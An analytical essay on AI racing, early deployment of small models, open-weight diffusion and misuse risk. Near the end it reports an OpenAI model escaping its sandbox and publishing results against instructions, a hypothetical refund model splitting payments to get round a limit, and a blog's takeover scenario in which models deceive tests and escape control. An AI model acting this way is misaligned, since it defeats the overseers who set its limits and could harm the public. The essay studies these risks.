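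This example holds spending constant. In practice, the biggest investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else, and they can keep some of their discoveries secret. Both widen the gap. Smaller developers can still gain access to the leader's capabilities by using its model through an online service or downloading its parameters, if the leader offers either.

How much the lead is worth depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. Once accuracy is that high, a better model is hardly more useful, so followers catch up and the advantage of being first shrinks. Checking routine invoices may be similar. For work like this, the claim that diffusion calms races is quite convincing, although a leader that has built its model into products people already use may keep its customers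 anyway.

Other tasks reward whoever is best, even by a small margin. A slightly faster trading program can take nearly all the profit from a pricing error, and a slightly better legal argument can win the case. In such tasks, the leader can keep dominating however good everyone else's models are. A leader may also be the only one with a new ability for a while, if that ability appears only above a certain level of performance. A much stronger system would presumably matter most in these two situations, so giving everyone a small model does little to reduce the reward for winning where racing is most worrying.

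In its review of 2025 trends, Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open-weight models as perpetually catching up with closed ones. Open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models can do something more valuable.

### After ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei weighed fame and fortune against the possible consequences. He held the model back and later explained on a podcast, according to NDTV, that releasing it could have pressured other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks.

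OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google reacted much as Amodei had feared. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald describes the next two months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red", and the company's founders returned to review its AI strategy. A panel of senior executives met within two weeks of the release to discuss its AI projects. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

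Internal slides also listed accuracy and safety among Google's priorities for the search chatbot. The slides set a lower bar for other products, where Google aimed to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. This looks like a team choosing a lower p, but the report doesn't show that Google's standards had been higher before ChatGPT.

Investors moved quickly too. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reports that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose from about $3 billion in 2022 to $25 billion in 2023, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell that year. Some of the money went to OpenAI's rivals, including Anthropic, which suggests that the number of competitors rose.

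Three years of wide use didn't calm the competition. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that by late 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and Google's Gemini 650 million monthly users. In December OpenAI declared its own code red in response to Gemini 3. Altman postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT, and promised a new reasoning model within a week.

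Few of those users were competing to build AI. A developer's enmity towards its rivals depends on what it would lose to them, and a company with 800 million users has a lot to lose. Wide use may therefore have raised the stakes for the companies that provide the models, even while lowering them for everyone else.

### After DeepSeek's R1

R1 is a better test in one respect, because it made strong abilities available to anyone at a low price. Investors at first reacted as if it had made the leaders' spending less worthwhile. Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping $600 billion off its value, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). If companies had agreed with investors, they would have cut their spending plans, as advocates of early deployment would expect when there is less to gain from leading.

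Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft kept raising their capital spending after R1 came out. Their combined spending was $151 billion in 2023 and $246 billion in 2024, according to the Irish Times. Shortly after R1's release, they forecast more than $320 billion for 2025. They spent $359 billion that year, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). By May 2026 they planned to spend up to $725 billion that year, according to Bloomberg's *US Big Tech ratchets up AI spending to $725b this year* (2026).

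| Year | Capital spending by the four companies | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $151 billion | |
| 2024 | $246 billion | +63% |
| 2025 | $359 billion | +46% |
| 2026 (plans in May) | Up to $725 billion | Up to +102% |

These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and they don't show that R1 caused the increase. Spending had grown faster in the year before R1 than in the year it came out, and customers were already asking for more computing power than the companies could supply.

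The executives' explanations are more informative. Amazon's Andy Jassy argued that when computing gets cheaper, customers think of new things to build and usually spend more in total, according to The Star's *What DeepSeek?* (2025). For example, if the price of an answer falls to a tenth and customers ask for 20 times as many, spending doubles. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told employees that competition was good, "but we need to make sure that we win". He saw heavy investment in data centres as an advantage over a small, nimble competitor.

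Altman responded most directly, calling R1 impressive, promising much better models and adding that "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Executives have reasons to sound confident in front of investors and staff, but a smaller prize should discourage companies from bringing releases forward, as Altman said OpenAI would.

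Cheaper and weaker models may provoke less of a reaction. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes a quiet period for Chinese AI from late July to October 2026. Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which favor speed and low cost over maximum ability, and hardly anyone paid attention. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept releasing major models. The cheap models don't seem to have started a race, and they didn't slow the one already under way. This is one Chinese commentator's account of three months, but the case is closer to the policy in question than ChatGPT or R1.

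### Would the race have started anyway?

Defenders of early release argue that ChatGPT affected only when the race began, because any comparable chatbot would have started the same one. They add that a later race would have begun with more unused chips and better methods.

The first half of this defence is plausible. Anthropic had a model months before ChatGPT came out, and Google had already let a small number of people try a chatbot called LaMDA. According to Goldman, Pichai said in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had many problems when OpenAI released ChatGPT. So OpenAI seems to have brought the rush forward by months rather than years.

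How much ChatGPT's release sped up AI depends on what investors respond to. If they respond to visible capabilities, GPT-4 would have drawn them in a few months later anyway. If money and talent arrive only after a long period of excitement, hiring and fundraising, each month of earlier release brought investment forward by about a month. The world may get some of that time back if progress is slower later.

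The claim about a larger overhang is weaker, at least for hardware. Without the buying rush of 2023, factories would have had fewer orders, and much of that hardware would have come later. Scientists would still have kept finding better methods in the meantime, so a later rush would have started with more unused research but not necessarily many more spare chips.

Even if the whole defence is right, it shows only that early release did little extra harm. If a race begins whenever a striking product appears, releasing the product early doesn't prevent the race. Supporters of premise 5 can use the defence to argue that deployment adds little to racing, but they still need separate evidence that the prize is smaller.

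The defence is stronger for a small model deployed in 2026 than it was for ChatGPT. Companies already plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so few investors are likely to decide that AI is worth funding because of one more cheap model. For the same reason, the leading companies are unlikely to slow down because of it.

### How quickly others catch up

The gap between leaders and followers affects how much leaders gain from being ahead and how long they benefit. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first date when a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score on an index of many tests.

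On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The gap grows every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By the same measure, R1 was 130 days behind at launch, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024. Followers have therefore stayed within a few months of the leaders for more than two years, with no clear trend.

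Other estimates of the gap are similar or longer. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, puts the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer figure may be more accurate. The real lag is also longer if companies reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

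A short lag should make each new model less profitable, since its maker has the market to itself for only a few months. It also makes it more costly not to release a new model. As a made-up example, suppose a leader whose rivals are at least a year behind earns $1 billion a month from its old model and would earn $1.2 billion a month from a new one. The new model would bring in an extra $2.4 billion over the year.

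Now suppose rivals have already matched the old model, which cuts the leader's earnings from it to $0.2 billion a month. A new model would bring in $1 billion a month until rivals matched it too. If that took three months, the new model would again be worth an extra $2.4 billion. If it took four, the new model would be worth an extra $3.2 billion, and the leader would have more reason to hurry than when it had no close rivals.

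Faster diffusion can therefore weaken or strengthen the incentive to race. It weakens the leader's incentive only if rivals copy each new model so quickly that building it is hardly worthwhile. Rivals lag by three months or more and sales are growing rapidly, so the leaders evidently still think it is worthwhile.

### Small models arrive after large ones

The argument for early deployment works only if people get small models before they get a much stronger system. But a small model usually reaches a given level of ability after a large one has, often because its developer learned from the large one.

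One common method is distillation. A developer sends a large model many questions and trains a smaller model to produce similar answers. The smaller model gains some of the larger one's abilities without its developer having to develop them from scratch. Companies use this legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In a joint advisory from September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse several Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it makes their development significantly faster and cheaper.

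According to 佘, Moonshot AI, one of the accused companies, attributes the progress of its Kimi K3 model to original design work. 佘 also argues that Chinese models don't depend entirely on copying, because K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This isn't conclusive, since the defences may have been incomplete and Moonshot could have collected answers from American models earlier. But even a developer that copies nothing can learn from a larger model what is possible.

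The lag for small models is longer than in Raschka's figures, because the leading open-weight models aren't small. Kimi's website describes K3.1 Pro as a "3T-class" model, meaning about three trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer. Someone who wants the same ability on ordinary hardware has to wait for further compression or better methods.

This leaves less time for small models to fill niches. Count the months from the day a large model first reaches some level of ability. Let d be the month in which a small model reaches the same level, a the number of months that institutions need to adopt it, and T the month in which a much stronger system arrives. The time left over is

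T − d − a

If a small model follows after nine months and a typical company needs nine more to put it to work, the company finishes in month 18. That leaves six months to spare if a system arrives in month 24, and none if it arrives in month 18. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, the best models could handle tasks almost six times as long by the time the small model comes out, and 32 times as long by the time the company has adopted it.

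Building the large model sooner doesn't help if the small model and the much stronger system both arrive earlier by the same amount. Faster distillation helps because it lowers d without necessarily changing T. A company can start distilling its own large model before releasing it, but outsiders normally have to wait until they can query it. Policies meant to produce small models from many independent developers therefore tend to depend on somebody releasing a frontier model first.

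Companies could also start with the large model and switch to a small one once it is available. They would gain d months of experience, and the small model would then bring in users who couldn't afford the large one. This is probably the most realistic way to start early, and many businesses already do something similar. But until the switch, companies would be paying for frontier models, and their money would go to the developers most likely to build the much stronger system.

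## Does early use prepare society more than it helps attackers?

Suppose a company has had a small model for six months when a much stronger system arrives. Those months help only if its staff learned something that still applies, which is the institutional part of premise 3. Under premise 5, the gain must also outweigh the harm done by people who use the same small models to attack others.

Early use teaches people things that planning misses. But organisations learn slowly, and some lessons go out of date once models can work for days on their own. Attackers can usually adopt a new tool faster than the organisations they attack. Early release looks like a reasonable trade-off for weak models that a supplier can withdraw, but a much worse one for open-weight models that give the public a dangerous ability sooner than it would otherwise have had it.

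### Learning while mistakes are cheap

Supporters of early deployment expect it to expose failures while little depends on the models. Regulators can then write rules for problems they have seen, and engineers can build defences before a stronger system makes the same problems worse.

Financial markets offer a precedent. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators responded with new curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also mention an early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

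Some early failures put people at risk. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors far too many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the problem. Hospitals learned something useful from these failures, but real patients were exposed to them.

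OpenAI made the general argument for early deployment in its 2023 plans. It wanted to keep learning by deploying less powerful versions of the technology, to minimise "one shot to get it right" scenarios. It added that planning in a vacuum is very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far.

This is a good reason to release a weak system before a strong one, but it doesn't settle how many people should use it. If a failure occurs in a fraction q of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

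1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A trial of 50,000 conversations has a 99% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, but only a 0.5% chance of revealing one that occurs once in ten million. The developer would need about 50 million conversations for a 99% chance of seeing the rarer failure. Wide use therefore helps mostly with finding rare failures, provided that somebody notices and reports them. It also helps with finding local failures, because a bank can't learn from a hospital's experience which of its own procedures will break.

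### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI tried a cautious form of early release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. It released only a smaller version at first, because it feared people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text, and then released larger versions in stages. This is a close precedent for deploying small models first, since the public could use a weak model while a stronger one of the same kind stayed private.

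The staged release of GPT-2 produced some evidence. Six months in, OpenAI reported that Cornell researchers had found synthetic text could convince people. Two other groups of developers had adopted similar staged releases, and OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that year OpenAI published the largest version, partly to help people detect text generated by the model. Others had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give future developers a complete test case to study.

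In 2025 OpenAI looked back on this episode less favourably. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it says it used to imagine AGI arriving in a single moment. On that view it made sense to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes what seems to be an earlier wording, which called the caution "disproportionate".

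Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected. He had helped decide how to release GPT-2, and he argued that the release was "100% consistent" with the company's current philosophy because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that he also said many experts had welcomed the caution, given what was known at the time. It also notes that OpenAI's new view suits its commercial strategy.

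Brundage's objection matters because "iterative deployment" can mean either waiting after each release for evidence about the next step, or releasing quickly and fixing problems afterwards. The second policy works only if the developer can still change or withdraw the model. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, but that doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because the decision has to be judged by what was known at the time.

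### How much ability goes unused

If people already made full use of AI, they would learn little more from early deployment. OpenAI's January 2026 study of the capability overhang is the most prominent attempt to measure how far people are from making full use of it.

OpenAI counted each user's reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working through a problem before it answers. It calls the total a user's "thinking capabilities" and treats it as a measure of how demanding that person's requests are. To make the comparison fair, it included only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month and have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

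Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much thinking as the median user, and almost three times as much per message. They therefore seem to send a little over twice as many messages (7/3 is about 2.3), so part of the gap comes from asking more often rather than harder questions. OpenAI employees used 15 times as much thinking as the median subscriber. Among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as much thinking per subscriber as the lagging ones.

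OpenAI acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. Where $20 is a large share of income, the people who pay it may be unusually keen users, which might help explain why Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest average use. The study also leaves out the most expensive subscriptions and most use through other companies' software, so OpenAI thinks it understates the overhang.

A more basic problem is that the sevenfold figure compares users with one another, not with what the models can do. If every subscriber used twice as much thinking, the ratio would still be seven, even though people would be using much more of the models' ability. The ratio could also fall to one because the heaviest users gave up.

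The German technology site Heise raises other objections in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*. OpenAI can't see how much people in each country use other companies' models. Its figures show that Singaporeans send ChatGPT more coding requests than other people do, but not that heavier use makes a country more productive. OpenAI also reported that 19% of active users at business customers had never used data analysis, but Heise replies that some of them may have no data to analyse.

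Heise also points out that OpenAI would benefit most from the increased use it recommends. Subscriptions don't cover its costs, and governments that depended on its services would have a reason to keep it from going bankrupt. The study leads into an offer of partnerships with governments, and Osborne, who runs that programme, announced its expansion on the day the study came out. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a seller's study based on how much customers use its product is weak evidence that using more of it would prepare them for anything.

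### Access is not enough

OpenAI agrees that access alone won't close the gap. Its study distinguishes access from "agency", the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. Among the same business customers, 14% of active users had never tried a reasoning model and 12% had never used search, though their employers were paying for both. Estonia went beyond providing accounts by building ChatGPT into every secondary school, and over 60% of teachers now use it weekly for tasks such as planning and grading.

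Narayanan and Kapoor expect the wider process to take decades. They stress that adoption depends on how much people use AI, not on whether it is available. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They compare AI with electricity, whose benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

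Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so each one has to learn for itself how to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think strict safety requirements slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. Their evidence comes from much weaker models than those of late 2026. Better models do remove some of the work of adoption, but organisations still need to reorganise.

A more recent account, Ethan Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), suggests that the bottleneck is now the organisation rather than the technology. Mollick, who studies AI at work, reports that almost every company he speaks to has a few teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive within a year. This has led to infighting and strain rather than a company-wide boom. Current AI systems are built around one person working with one or more agents, so a company that gives AI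 to 10,000 employees gets 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation.

Mollick also describes an experiment at Google in which learning by deployment went well. Researchers placed an AI teammate on more than 20 real teams for five months. It did a lot of useful work, but when someone casually asked about a poster, it shared a link to a draft that the owner had not wanted anyone to see. It also repeatedly contacted senior people about minor problems. These mistakes were embarrassing but hurt nobody, and a company that had made them would know to restrict what such a system can share before giving it access to merger documents or medical files.

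Slow adoption is a reason to start early, but it also limits what an early start can achieve. Suppose a full reorganisation takes ten years at a steady pace and the stronger system is three years away. When that system arrives, an organisation that starts today will be 30% reorganised, and one that starts next year will be 20% reorganised. The extra year helps, but neither organisation will be ready.

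### Whether the lessons carry over

Learning from weak models also helps less if strong ones fail differently. Alexander says OpenAI's supporters might argue that global warming gets worse with every fraction of a degree, whereas AI isn't dangerous until some specific point, and that GPT-3 didn't hurt anyone. This argument makes early deployment look harmless but also less instructive, because people can't learn much about a danger from models too weak to pose it.

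OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that keeps a program away from other systems, but the new one kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posted its results on a public website, although its instructions were to share them only on an internal channel.

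OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour. Staff paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the model's work from start to finish. They then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

OpenAI concluded that the experience supports iterative deployment, and it does in the sense that real use revealed a problem the tests had missed. But that use was limited, closely watched, and of the strong model itself. Hundreds of millions of people had used weaker models for years without giving OpenAI a test that would have caught the problem. Experience with those models had also encouraged controls that check one action at a time, which the strong model could get past through a series of steps that each looked acceptable.

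The same thing could happen to the retailer whose model is allowed to refund up to $50 without approval. After an upgrade, a model working towards a customer satisfaction target might give the same person three $40 refunds, so the retailer would also need to limit the total. It might never have noticed this gap while using its small model if that model handled each request separately.

The lessons a company learns about its own organisation probably stay useful longer than familiarity with one model's mistakes. Knowing who can stop a payment, where the backups are and how to run for a week without its AI will still help the company when it changes models.

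The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rejects learning by deployment for the most powerful systems. Its *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. The argument doesn't rule out using small models for tasks like invoices, but it does mean that experience with them can't replace knowing how to control a superintelligence, because nobody could correct a mistake that killed everyone.

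### The adaptation buffer

Dangerous abilities spread while organisations learn. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why this is hard to stop in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few huge computing clusters. But any fixed level of ability soon gets cheap, so to keep everyone from getting AI that can, for example, help a novice attack a power grid, a government has to watch more and more people and smaller and smaller machines.

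Toner therefore proposes making the most of what she calls the adaptation buffer, the limited time between when an ability first appears in frontier models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparation need not involve AI. Her examples include training critical infrastructure operators, planning how to recover from a major cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment for an epidemic.

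If the buffer lasts B months and preparation takes P months, society is exposed for

P − B

months, or not at all if B is larger. Suppose that P is 12 and B is 7, which leaves five months of exposure. If deliberate early diffusion cuts B to 4, the experience people gain from it must cut P to 9 just to break even. If it cuts P only to 10, exposure rises to six months.

Early diffusion shortens the buffer only when a release makes an ability public sooner than it would otherwise have been. A new small model that is no better at hacking than models people can already download gives attackers nothing new. But developers can shorten the buffer by accident, because most small models are general-purpose, and a model that is better at writing software will usually also be better at finding flaws in it.

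The buffer may be short even if no one tries to shorten it. Toner thought in early 2025 that an ability that had needed a world-class cluster often took a couple of years to reach a gaming chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a shorter lag: in August 2025, models that fit on consumer hardware matched the frontier of a year or less before. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

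Wide use could lengthen the buffer by giving earlier warning, since in Toner's account the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability. Millions of users might discover what a model can do before its developer's tests reveal it. But developers can also learn this from controlled trials that measure how much a model helps novices, which Toner recommends. Most of the preparations on her list, such as stockpiling masks, don't depend on wide use either.

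Society can restrict access to AI while also adapting to it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI can do, and defines resilience as the capacity to adapt. Toner likewise supports modest delays that give defenders time. But she is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people, which is the situation early deployment is meant to prepare society for.

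### Attacks with cheap open models

The buffer for cyberattacks was about half a year in 2026. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months between leading open-weight models and the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap was four or five months on short tasks and close to seven on long attacks against simulated networks. Those networks had no human defenders, so a model that succeeds against them may still fail against a well-run company. The two organisations tested different models in different ways, so their results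 don't show that the gap grew between July and October.

Attackers are already using such models. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or closed models accessed through illegal resellers, with software originally made for testing a company's own defences. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

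The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave the typical attacker no ability that was previously out of reach. The NCSC thought that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, although later tools may be stealthier.

This gives some support to the case for early deployment, because when a clumsy attack leads an organisation to fix an old vulnerability, the benefit lasts and the harm is fairly small. But the victims suffer that harm, and most of them could have learned the same lesson from years-old advice they had ignored. If organisations neglect basic security because it has no budget or nobody to push for it, another year of attacks may not change much.

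Defenders are also using AI. In early November the NCSC's chief executive said flaws were being found and fixed faster than ever. The volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation at that point.

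A security fix protects people only once they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Developers can shorten that delay, but hospitals and factories often take much longer than browser makers to update their systems.

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains why attackers have the advantage for now. He quotes a security researcher's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. Defenders need a method that works, as attackers do, but they also need permission, money and the cooperation of colleagues who don't want their systems interrupted. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

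Mollick saw small teams inside companies gain quickly from AI, while large organisations gained slowly. A criminal group is usually a small team, and its target is often a large organisation. Wide access to the same model may therefore help the attacker sooner, even if the defender has more to gain in the end.

### Slower defences in biology

The case for learning from small failures is weaker in biology. A software company can write a fix in a day and send it to millions of computers in a week. Toner suggests biological defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens at once. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers these only as a sketch, but most would take years. In the formula, P is much larger than in cybersecurity, while B may be about the same.

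Biology also offers fewer chances to learn from small incidents. Companies face minor cyberattacks every day and can improve their defenses after each one. Nobody wants to learn from a series of minor biological attacks, and even one could spread and become a major one.

Toner judged that the buffer for one biological danger had begun by early 2025, because tests suggested that models would soon give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Open models have become much stronger since then, and some have few safeguards. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points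 out that when someone runs a capable model on local hardware, nobody else can detect misuse or enforce limits on its answers.

Permanent restrictions would also take great effort to enforce. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. It has been partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, whereas model parameters are files that anyone can copy.

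Biological attacks still need physical materials, so DNA screening can help no matter which model an attacker has. Developers could also try to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of small models meant for office work, which lose little without it. Early deployment with this precaution would be easier to justify than releasing general models and hoping society adapts in time.

### Models that a supplier can't withdraw

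The strength of premise 5 depends heavily on how companies deploy small models. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and switch the model off. These controls are imperfect, as the illegal resellers show, but a supplier that discovers a stolen or resold account can close it.

With open weights, the developer gives up these options permanently. AISI explains that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them where nobody is monitoring. But open weights also let a hospital keep its records on its own computers, adapt the model to its work and rely on it for years without worrying that the supplier will change or retire it. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run, for attackers as well as hospitals. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run on either of two closed models and an estimated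 $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

An invented example shows how much the ability to withdraw a model is worth. Suppose a new small model has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it brings benefits worth 10 a year for five years. Otherwise it does net harm of 50 a year, which becomes clear after one year. A supplier that hosts the model can then withdraw it, but if the model has open weights, the harm continues until defences catch up.

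| Deployment | Years of harm if the model is unsafe | Expected value over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn after a year | 1 | +30 |
| Open weights, defences ready after two years | 2 | +20 |
| Open weights, defences ready after four years | 4 | 0 |
| Open weights, defences not ready in time | 5 | −10 |

Open weights do little extra harm in this example when defences improve quickly, as they sometimes do in cybersecurity, but much more when defences take years, as in biology. The extra harm is also smaller if equally capable models are already available to download, because withdrawing one model would then achieve little. By late 2026, many small models had such equivalents, but new ones that put a recent frontier ability on ordinary hardware did not.

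A developer can combine hosted access with open release by hosting a small model first and publishing its parameters only after enough people have used it without serious trouble. This resembles the staged release of GPT-2 and lets the developer stop while it still knows little about how people will use the model. Hospitals that can't send records to an outside supplier would have to wait for the parameters, and a rival might publish a similar model in the meantime, as happened during GPT-2's release in 2019.

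## Should the frontier be slowed or held back at the same time?

The case for deploying small models early depends on their having time to take effect before a much stronger system arrives, but it doesn't settle what a company should do with its strongest models. A company could continue frontier development without restriction, build frontier models for its own use and release them late, slow frontier research while serving existing models to many more people, or stop frontier training altogether. It could deploy small models widely under any of these policies.

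Slowing research gives small models more time to spread. Delaying releases mostly hides progress from the people who need to adapt to it. Stopping training would give the most time but would be the hardest to enforce, and chips and ideas could build up until training resumed. None of these policies shrinks the hardware overhang unless someone also limits the supply of chips.

### Effects on the three overhangs

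| Policy | Hardware overhang | Niche overhang | Capability overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frontier runs on unchecked | Grows with revenue and investment | Small models fill some niches, but stronger ones soon replace them | Grows if models improve faster than organisations learn |
| Companies release frontier models late | Grows, and the developer's chips run the strongest model first | Small models face a larger jump when the release comes | Grows as fast, and outsiders can't practise with the newest abilities |
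| Companies slow research and serve existing models widely | Chips move to customers but can move back | Small models have longer to fill niches | Grows more slowly, or shrinks if research slows enough |
| Frontier training stops | Grows if chip production continues | Small models have the longest time to fill niches | Shrinks as organisations catch up |

The capability overhang depends on how fast organisations learn. Suppose models improve in equal steps, the frontier advances three steps a year, and organisations start three steps behind and take up one step a year. If nothing slows the frontier, they are seven steps behind after two years. If companies instead delay the release of each model by six months, organisations are still seven steps behind the best model, and one and a half of those steps aren't available to them.

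If research runs at half speed, organisations end up four steps behind, which is still more than at the start. If training stops, they end up one step behind. The numbers are invented, but any slowdown shrinks this overhang only if it makes the frontier move more slowly than adoption.

### Letting the frontier run

If frontier work isn't limited, only the clawback could recover the time lost through deployment, and progress since 2023 shows little sign of one. Organisations that adopt AI slowly would keep falling further behind the newest models.

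Lawmakers have the same problem. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that legislating is difficult when passing a bill takes longer than a model generation. Releasing models step by step also works less well if an open-weight equivalent appears while defenders are still adjusting to a model such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, expects politicians to intervene bluntly if nobody prepares a better way to slow down. They might ban new models or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Such an order would put existing models into very wide use, but as an unplanned emergency measure.

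### Holding back releases

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos inside the company on February 24, 2026, and had not released it to the public four months later. Such a delay creates an internal-public gap, a difference in capability between the models a company uses internally and those it has released. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues that companies shouldn't delay a release unless they also slow development and their own internal use.

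The post describes an AI takeover as a two-step cycle. First, a company uses an AI in its own research to help build a more capable successor. Then the company releases the successor to the public. If the successor has the goal and the ability to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it to help build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

A safety check just before release may come too late, even though the disaster happens after release. The released model's goals depend on the AI that did the research, and by the time a company has a model able to take over, that model may be good enough to appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre people who want to hold it back, or escape. The company will also face pressure from rivals and customers to release it.

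The post illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. Company and government leaders defer to the successor by December. Humanity dies in 2030, long after the chance to intervene has passed.

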